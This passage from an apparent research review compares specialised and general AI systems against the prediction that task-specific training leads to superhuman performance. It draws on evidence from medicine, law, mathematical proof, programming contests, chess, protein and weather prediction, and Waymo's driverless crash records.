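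When medical training helps, it may mostly help the model remember facts. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. When the models had to rely on memory, AI judges rated the conclusions of MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, significantly higher than Gemma's. When both models could read relevant source material, neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference. A hospital that can give a model the right documents may therefore gain little from medical training, at least for this kind of work.

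Training on the task had a much larger effect in *Future Querying* (2026), which asked models what would later happen to patients. Without further training, frontier general models did best. Two small medical models, BioMistral-7B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, did worse than most of the others, including the general models closest to them. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the task. MedGemma had been the weakest, but its accuracy on real hospital records rose by 21.5 points, to about the level of a Gemma model with three times as many parameters. All three models ended up with accuracies between 43% and 46%.

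This result supports Ngo's first premise for a specific task, rather than for medicine as a whole. MedGemma's medical training did not prepare it to predict what would happen to patients, but examples of that exact task helped a great deal. The result is also one of the few recent ones to suggest that specialised training can reduce running costs, since a hospital that asks the same kind of question many times a day could use a model a third of the size. However, at 43–46% accuracy, none of the three models is accurate enough for a hospital to rely on.

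### Tables of measurements and medical images

Specialised systems have kept more of their lead where the data is not text. Hospitals store laboratory results and vital signs as tables of measurements over time. *ClinicRealm* found that conventional machine learning and models designed for such records were still the best at predicting deaths and readmissions from them, provided that they had enough patients to learn from. General models came close on these records and did better on written notes, so the form of the data mattered more than what was being predicted.

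The strongest evidence for task-specific training in medicine comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each set of breast X-rays. In the other, Transpara, an AI system trained on breast X-rays, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

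Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers found between screening rounds, many of which an earlier examination might have caught. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

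The MASAI trial is much better evidence than an exam, because it tested AI on a task in the care of real patients. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the AI took over part of the reading and made none of the final decisions. The trial didn't include a general model.

General models have struggled with radiology images. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested radiologists, trainees and several general models on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the trainees 45%, while GPT-5, the best model in the original test, scored 30%. The same group reported about 51% for Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later, so these scores go out of date quickly.

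These results don't show whether a specialist model would beat a current general model at the same image task. *Radiology's Last Exam* used unusual cases, which are also hard for a specialist model to learn because few labelled examples exist. Breast screening, by contrast, is one narrow task with an enormous archive of images whose outcomes doctors eventually learn. A fair test would let both models learn from that archive. The specialist's advantage may come from the labelled images, which a general model can also use, as the retinal experiments by Isztl and colleagues suggest.

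### Law

The closest thing to a test of Ngo's legal example, an AI that learns from court documents, is a model that OpenAI built with Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms. OpenAI wrote in April 2024 that Harvey had first tried ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval, but found both inadequate for researching past cases. The two companies then further trained one of OpenAI's general models on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of US case law. Lawyers at ten large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

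The margin is very large, but both companies had an interest in the result. According to OpenAI, lawyers usually preferred the custom model because its answers were longer and more complete, which is a weaker achievement than better legal reasoning. The model also combined general and specialised training, since the case law was added after broad pretraining.

The case-law model's advantage seems to have been short-lived. In May 2025 Harvey announced that it would also offer general models from Anthropic and Google. It said that seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, now outperformed the original Harvey system on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test of legal work. Harvey didn't say whether the original system included the case-law model, so this isn't a direct comparison between that model and the seven. Still, a company that had paid for a specialist model concluded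 that it could serve lawyers better by choosing among general models and building legal software around them.

Independent tests of legal tools suggest that much of their advantage comes from retrieval, as it may for OpenEvidence. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and to GPT-4 without access to a legal database. GPT-4 got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support its claim 43% of the time, compared with 33% for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool and 17% for Lexis+ AI. A lawyer would still have had to check everything the commercial tools produced.

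By October 2025 the gap had almost closed. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three legal research tools with human lawyers and with ChatGPT using web search. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools but scored several points lower on citing suitable authorities. Better access to legal sources would explain that pattern, even if the legal tools had no special training in law.

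Legal exams add little further evidence. Nori and colleagues included a multiple-choice test of professional law among eight tests outside their main medical set. Medprompt raised GPT-4's average score across the eight by about 7 points, much the same as in medicine, which suggests that the method isn't specific to one field. The tests didn't measure whether GPT-4 could draft a contract that both sides would sign.

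### From single tasks to a profession

An exam question is easier than a doctor's work partly because it contains the information needed to answer it. A doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. The recent comparisons mostly don't test these decisions. Vishwanath and colleagues used only HealthBench prompts that required a single answer. Feng and colleagues removed follow-up questions, as well as requests for translation, documentation or summaries. This left questions such as which drug is safe in pregnancy or how large a lump in the lung must be to count as a mass. Answering them well is a real part of medical practice, but doctors have long been able to look up some of the answers in a medical library.

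Good answers also don't guarantee better care. Ghassemi told Spichak there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman replied, in effect, that nobody expects a reference work to do that. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence to general models, said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it makes. If doctors have to judge each answer before acting on it, even a tool that scores well saves them time but doesn't replace them.

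MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it followed patients long enough to see which cancers the screening had missed. It covers one task within one specialty, and law firms have no equivalent trial showing that clients do as well when an AI handles part of their case. Such a trial would be harder to run, since two cases are rarely alike and a client can lose despite excellent advice. Harvey's lawyers could say within minutes which answer they preferred, but a flaw in a contract may not matter until a dispute years later.

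Ngo's suggestion therefore remains possible but unproven in both fields. Breast screening shows that a system trained on one medical task can save specialists a lot of work when labelled images are plentiful. For text, general models have removed much of the need for separate medical and legal models. Some specialised products still do better, but that may be because of their documents and design. To automate most tasks in either profession, developers would need data on many tasks, such as examining patients and negotiating settlements, that hospitals and law firms seldom record in a usable form.

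## Comparisons in mathematics, programming, games and scientific prediction

Results in chess, mathematics and programming contests can be checked, and weather forecasts can be compared with the weather that follows. If Ngo is right about tasks with plenty of data, specialised systems should do well in these fields, and they have. He didn't say how long they should stay ahead, and this has varied greatly between fields.

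### Mathematics

In July 2024, two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this was the first time AI had reached medal standard in a top mathematical competition. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest of the six, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

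AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert and colleagues described its training in *Nature* in 2025. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. A version of Gemini, Google's general model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inexact, but AlphaProof could still practise on them. It tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest olympiad problems, it also generated many variants of each problem and practised on those before returning to the original.

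AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a hand-built engine that deduces facts from a diagram. When the engine can't make further progress, the language model suggests an extra point or line. DeepMind trained the language model on a very large set of computer-generated theorems and proofs.

Both systems support Ngo's first premise, and AlphaProof also shows how a checkable outcome can make up for a shortage of human examples. But its training was only partly task-specific, since AlphaProof began with broad pretraining and relied on a general model to produce its practice problems. It also had easier conditions than the students. People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and the system spent up to three days on some of them, whereas students get nine hours for all six.

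A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points, enough for gold, with general reasoning models. The models read the 2025 problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model used no tools and no Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). The IMO's markers graded Google's answers, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request.

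Neither company has published its full training method. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and hints for olympiad problems. Both models could do many things besides mathematics, but they had certainly been trained on it, as frontier models now are on a large scale. Their gold medals are therefore weak evidence for transfer from unrelated tasks.

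Specialists improved over the same period. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that write proofs in Lean. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and AxiomProver solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent, whose developers gave Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 a set of tools for working in Lean, also solved all 12. A general model and a specialist therefore tied on the same problems in the same formal language. The tie doesn't show which was stronger, because there were only 12 problems and both systems solved them all. The systems may also have used very different amounts of computation.

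### Unsolved problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them.

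It is still uncertain how many of these results are correct. Leech and colleagues say that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean version.

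A Lean proof is much stronger evidence, but it only establishes the statement as written in Lean. Someone still has to check that this is what mathematicians meant, and by 10 October nobody had confirmed that for the October results. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, had a related issue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different route.

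Checking has also been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unverified in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who found the result useful but doubted that anyone understood the proof.

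Even if half of the claimed full solutions turned out to be wrong, more than a hundred would remain, which would be remarkable. But this is stronger evidence about AI in general than about specialists and generalists, because OpenAI has not named the model or explained how it was trained. In May 2026, an earlier OpenAI model, which the company described as general-purpose, settled a geometry question that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) discusses that result alongside the work of Axiom, a specialist company. Its system, AxiomProver, had also solved open research problems, in some cases producing a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours without human help. At that point neither approach had a clear lead in research.

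The two approaches also seem to perform similarly at formalisation, which means translating existing proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that Anthropic said in November that it could do the same in 30 hours. In November, Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Independent experts were satisfied with both formalisations.

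The best-verified major result so far came from a person working with a general model. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge found the general approach, and an internal version of Claude worked out crucial later steps, some of which he says he has not yet mastered.

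Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. In the same 72news.ru report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London says that mathematics has always been about building structures and understanding them. A proof that nobody can follow contributes little to that, and explanations are much harder to score than proofs. Ngo suggested that task-specific training might automate most mathematical tasks. His case was strongest for proof, where specialist models reached medal standard first, but general models caught up within a year.

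### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist model with a later general model, both built by OpenAI. OpenAI based the specialist, o1-ioi, on o1, a language model it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It trained o1 further on hard programming problems and added a strategy that people had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI).

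The strategy first split each problem into its separately marked parts. For each part, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, and the system ran them on test inputs the model had also written. The system then grouped programs whose outputs matched, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning but had no contest strategy. For the IOI, OpenAI had it write 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. The table also gives ratings from simulated contests on CodeForces, a programming competition website.

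| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd | not reported |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th | 396 |

The IOI's maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360. o1-ioi competed live, with ten hours for the six problems, and finished in the middle of the field. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, using a version whose training data ended before the contest. OpenAI also searched for leaked problems and found none.

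Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, of which 134 came from extra training and the rest from a hand-built strategy for choosing answers. The next general model, o3, scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. OpenAI didn't test o3 with that strategy, so the comparison can't show whether specialising would have improved o3 as well.

When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem, without any strategy for choosing among them, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. It could already write good enough programs, but with only 50 submissions it couldn't reliably pick them out. o3 had learned to do some of the checking of its programs itself. On some problems it wrote a second, simple but slow program and compared the two programs' answers. People had designed a similar check for o1-ioi.

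Hand-built strategies remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped and ranked large numbers of programs in much the same way, and brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal standard on the 2025 IOI. Special training is also still used. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full programme, with selected problems, artificial examples and reinforcement learning on programs that a computer can run and score. Developers who can't afford the largest general model may find special training the cheaper way to reach a given level of performance.

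Contest strategies also tend to be too narrow for ordinary software work, which often has no public tests for filtering programs. With no special strategy for choosing answers, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. This suggests the improvement went well beyond contests. The size of the gain is less reliable, because OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in the benchmark and signs that models had seen some of its problems in training.

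### Chess

Specialists have kept a far larger lead in chess. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the strength of general models by having them play a chess engine at adjustable levels. The best, o3 on a low reasoning setting, had an Elo rating of about 758, roughly the level of a beginner. Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, has since improved to a rating of about 3,600 on lists of computer players, and it can run on a phone. The two scales aren't the same, and the general models of 2026 probably play a good deal better than o3, but the gap to close is enormous.

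Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, can play chess well when trained specifically on it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a transformer trained on 10 million chess games in which Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves. The network had 270 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people without searching through future moves. It therefore played far better than a vastly larger network trained on a broad range of data.

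Much of what general models know about chess seems to come from chess data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mention that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, and that OpenAI kept only those by players rated 1,800 or higher. A model also learns the names of openings and the reasons for a plan from chess books, so it can explain a position to a learner, which Stockfish can't. But choosing a move depends on exact calculation in a position that may never have occurred before, and general advice about controlling the centre doesn't help much with that.

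Language would help more if the rules changed. A language model could read a description of a new variant and start playing at once, though probably badly, whereas programmers would have to modify Stockfish and retrain AlphaZero. This advantage hardly matters for a game that people play millions of times.

### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists can spend months determining one shape by experiment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict these shapes, using about 170,000 known structures. AlphaFold 2 also uses the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded chain.

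Meta's ESMFold draws on broader training within the same science. Its core is a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in tens of millions of protein sequences. Researchers can also use this model for other tasks, such as predicting the effects of mutations. Meta then trained ESMFold on known structures and on millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions. Lin and colleagues compared ESMFold with AlphaFold 2 in *Science* in 2023, using a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. On recently solved structures, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 and ESMFold 0.83. On harder proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, the averages were 0.85 and 0.68.

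The more specialised system was more accurate, especially on hard cases. But ESMFold is up to 60 times faster because it doesn't have to search for related proteins, and Meta used it to predict more than 600 million structures. Broad training within biology therefore led to the faster system, although one might have expected specialisation to do so.

Models trained mainly on text are not serious competitors in predicting protein structure. In 2024, Ille and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that GPT-4 could build rough models of single amino acids and a simple spiral chain, a far easier task than predicting the shape of a whole protein. Much newer general models also did poorly on the protein and DNA tasks where Intern-S1-Pro, which had trained on such sequences, did well. A text model can describe what a protein does and which experiments have involved it, but predicting its folded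 shape depends on numerical patterns across thousands of structures and sequences, few of which appear in prose.

GenCast, another DeepMind system, similarly learned to forecast weather from 40 years of global records. Price and colleagues compared it in *Nature* in 2024 with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based system, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. A physics model had helped produce the records GenCast learned from by filling in places without observations. Meteorologists had therefore already simulated the task, which Ngo thought impossible for a CEO's job.

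Microsoft's Aurora was trained more broadly, but only within Earth science. Bodnar and colleagues (*A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2025) pretrained it on more than a million hours of data from weather records, forecasts and climate simulations, then fine-tuned it separately for each kind of prediction. Aurora matched or beat the leading physics-based system on 74% of air-pollution targets and 86% of ocean-wave targets. Good pollution records cover only a few years, so the pollution result is an example of broad training making up for scarce task data. Aurora also did at least as well as GraphCast, a more specialised weather model, on 94% of targets. But Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast, so some of its advantage may come from its size rather than its broader training.

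Large archives can still contain few examples of the events that matter most. In a 2025 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data. The model then failed to predict cyclones of the highest category, although its training data still included plenty of weaker ones. When they removed the strongest cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast some of them there, which shows that it generalised from similar storms in other regions but not from weaker storms to stronger ones. A forecaster who needs warning of an unprecedented storm therefore has a reason to keep the physics-based system, whose equations still apply outside the range of past weather.

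In both weather and protein prediction, it is useful to distinguish models by the kind of data they are trained on. Aurora and ESMFold are generalists within their sciences, and training on a wide range of data helped both, with Aurora using measurements and ESMFold using protein sequences. Text contains explanations and equations of atmospheric physics, but not this morning's temperature at every altitude over the Pacific. A language model can turn a forecast into a flood warning that residents understand, but it needs another system to make the forecast.

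### Reading laboratory results

General models do much better when scientific work involves interpreting results rather than predicting them. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. Most questions come with evidence such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the model has to draw only the conclusions that the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%. Intern-S2 Preview-397B, the best specialised model that Han and colleagues single out, scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models.

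The averages are a poor measure of the effect of specialisation. All four specialised models belong to the Intern family, so the result may reflect one developer's methods. The 24 general models include the strongest from several of the world's richest AI companies. Han and colleagues did not match the groups for size or training, and they acknowledge that the comparison can't separate specialisation from those differences. To isolate its effect, they would need to test each specialised model against the general model it was built from, as in the medical comparisons.

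Their other findings help explain why scientific training might not have been enough. The typical model erred most often because it read images imprecisely, such as by taking the wrong value from a graph, and knowing more chemistry wouldn't correct that. The 28 models also averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned several. That fits Ngo's view that breadth makes a task harder, although cross-disciplinary questions may also be harder for other reasons.

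These questions have checkable answers, but much less task data than chess. Experts wrote them individually from papers and experiments, and there is no archive of millions of similar judgements. The specialist models in this test were trained on more scientific text, whereas AlphaFold was trained on the task it was tested on. The low scores of these specialists are therefore almost no evidence about how well systems trained like AlphaFold perform.

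### General models that use specialist tools

A general model can also pass part of a task to a specialised program. An assistant that sends every chess position to Stockfish and repeats the reply will play superhuman chess. Removing each part in turn shows that this ability comes from Stockfish, since the assistant plays weakly without it and Stockfish plays just as well alone. The assistant's success at chess therefore counts as a success for task-specific methods.

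In other cases both parts are necessary. ChemCrow, which Bran and colleagues described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that plan how to make a molecule. It planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent in an automated laboratory. Chemists rated its answers above those of GPT-4 alone, whereas GPT-4, when used as a rater, gave higher ratings to its own unaided answers, which were fluent but often wrong. The tools supplied much of the chemistry, and GPT-4 decided which tool to use and what to do with the result.

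That work is a skill in itself, and current models are uneven at it. Varambally and colleagues (*Zephyrus*, 2025) connected language models to weather data and forecasting programs. On simple questions these models did much better than models that had only text, but on the hardest questions they did little or no better. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and, in ten cases, the ability to run code. All eleven scored higher with the tools, but the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. The models corrected 708 wrong answers but got 250 wrong that they had previously got right. In nearly half of the new errors whose cause the researchers classified, the model had combined the new information badly with the original evidence. Web search and running code aren't specialist scientific tools, so the experiment can't show what a model would gain from one.

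Lean is a different sort of tool because it isn't trained on data. It can check a proof but can't find one, so when Claude solved the Putnam problems with Lean's help, the success was mostly due to Claude and its training. A specialised system can also depend on a general model, as AlphaProof did when it relied on Gemini for its practice problems.

When a general model with a specialist tool is the first system to automate a task, the success counts for whichever part supplied the ability that was previously missing. In weather forecasting, that is the specialist tool. In a job that requires choosing among dozens of tools, it may be the general model, and the system would look much like Drexler's collection of services, with the model as coordinator. Such systems also weaken the commercial case for making general models good at everything, since a company can add Stockfish to an assistant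 far more cheaply than it can train the assistant to play chess equally well.

A general model might also build the specialist itself. When o3 writes a simple program to check its own answer, it does this on a very small scale. A more capable model, given an archive of weather records and enough computing time, could perhaps train a forecasting system with little human help. This is close to Gleave's suggestion that narrow AIs could train other narrow AIs, except that the trainer would be general. The forecasting system would still need heavy training on weather data, but people would do much less of the work, so specialists would become worth building for many more tasks.

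## Self-driving cars on the road

Ngo was most confident about driving, where he expected task-specific training to reach a superhuman level first. Driving is also a better test than exams or contests, because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in ordinary traffic and US operators must report crashes to the federal government.

### How the cars learned to drive

Around 2020, a self-driving system usually consisted of separate components. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, Waymo, lists perception, mapping, prediction and planning. Perception software turned readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead. Mapping software supplied the lanes and junctions. Prediction software estimated where each object would be over the next few seconds,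 and planning software chose a path that avoided them.

Each component had its own source of task data. For perception, people labelled the objects in recorded scenes. Prediction needed no labels, because a recording shows where a cyclist went. Planning often relied partly on hand-written rules. Developers tested it by replaying recorded drives in simulation with changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out a second earlier.

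Separate components are easier to debug, but Hwang and colleagues point out that engineers have to decide in advance what each component passes to the next. If the perception component passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that she is looking at her phone. In an end-to-end system, one network learns to turn sensor data directly into a path, and training adjusts the whole network at once.

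Tesla moved towards end-to-end learning in 2024, when it began giving customers a version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in which a network trained on video of human driving replaced most of the hand-written driving code. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, has used end-to-end learning from the start. It reported in 2025 that a system developed mainly in Britain reached a similar standard in the United States after training on a few hundred hours of American driving. This is transfer between countries, but within the single task of driving.

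End-to-end learning does not by itself make a system more general. A network trained only on driving video is as specialised as a driving system built from separate components, so the switch to end-to-end learning is not evidence against Ngo's prediction.

Tesla's record is also hard to use as a test, because a person supervises the customer software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that its safety depends on both the network and the supervisor's ability to intervene. Tesla reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million for an average driver. Tesla's figure reflects the software and the supervisor together, and many of the cars in the average-driver figure are older and lack modern safety features.

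### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driving with nobody at the wheel. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo operates more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. The company reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

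The company compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported human crashes. The table gives the approximate numbers of crashes implied by the company's published reductions. The 95% intervals, calculated from those numbers, allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

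| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The improvement was largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. It was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169. Better driving can prevent a car from hitting the one in front, but it does less to stop other drivers from hitting it from behind.

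In 2025, Waymo's researchers published their method and results for 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The newer figures use the same method, but the company calculated them itself. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

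Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met or might have met that standard. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle in two of these crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

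Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

Waymo and the IIHS researchers find similar overall reductions in injury crashes, but their estimates of how often human drivers crash differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. For San Francisco, Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes, and Teoh and colleagues' gives about 76%. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is therefore strong, but the size of the difference in a particular city depends a lot on the benchmark.

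### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard, as Streetsblog USA (2026) argues. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. It cannot calculate the crash rate of such drivers on real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

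Human drivers also use older cars, and critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims suggest that newer cars explain very little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than for recent models. Bodily injury claims were 92% and 90% lower.

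A stronger objection is that many driverless cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang (2026) measured the effect across all US operators of driverless cars in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap, although cars with passengers may also travel on different routes and at different times.

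Jang's result concerns how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash. It means some of Waymo's reduction in injuries comes from carrying fewer people. But airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found a large reduction in crashes of all kinds.

Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the comparison have little snow. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The cars can also request help from a person at a remote centre in unusual situations, so people still supply some of the judgement.

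Waymo's cars are therefore "superhuman" in the limited sense that they crash much less per mile than the average driver on the surface streets of the cities where they operate. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, similarly calls them safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Ngo did not define "superhuman". If he meant a car that can drive better than a careful person anywhere and in any weather, nobody has demonstrated one yet.

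### Why ordinary miles are not enough

Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but average human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

At the same rate, average drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that caused serious injury or death. If all three were fatal, average drivers would have matched or beaten that record by chance about 15% of the time, and if only one was, about 2%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

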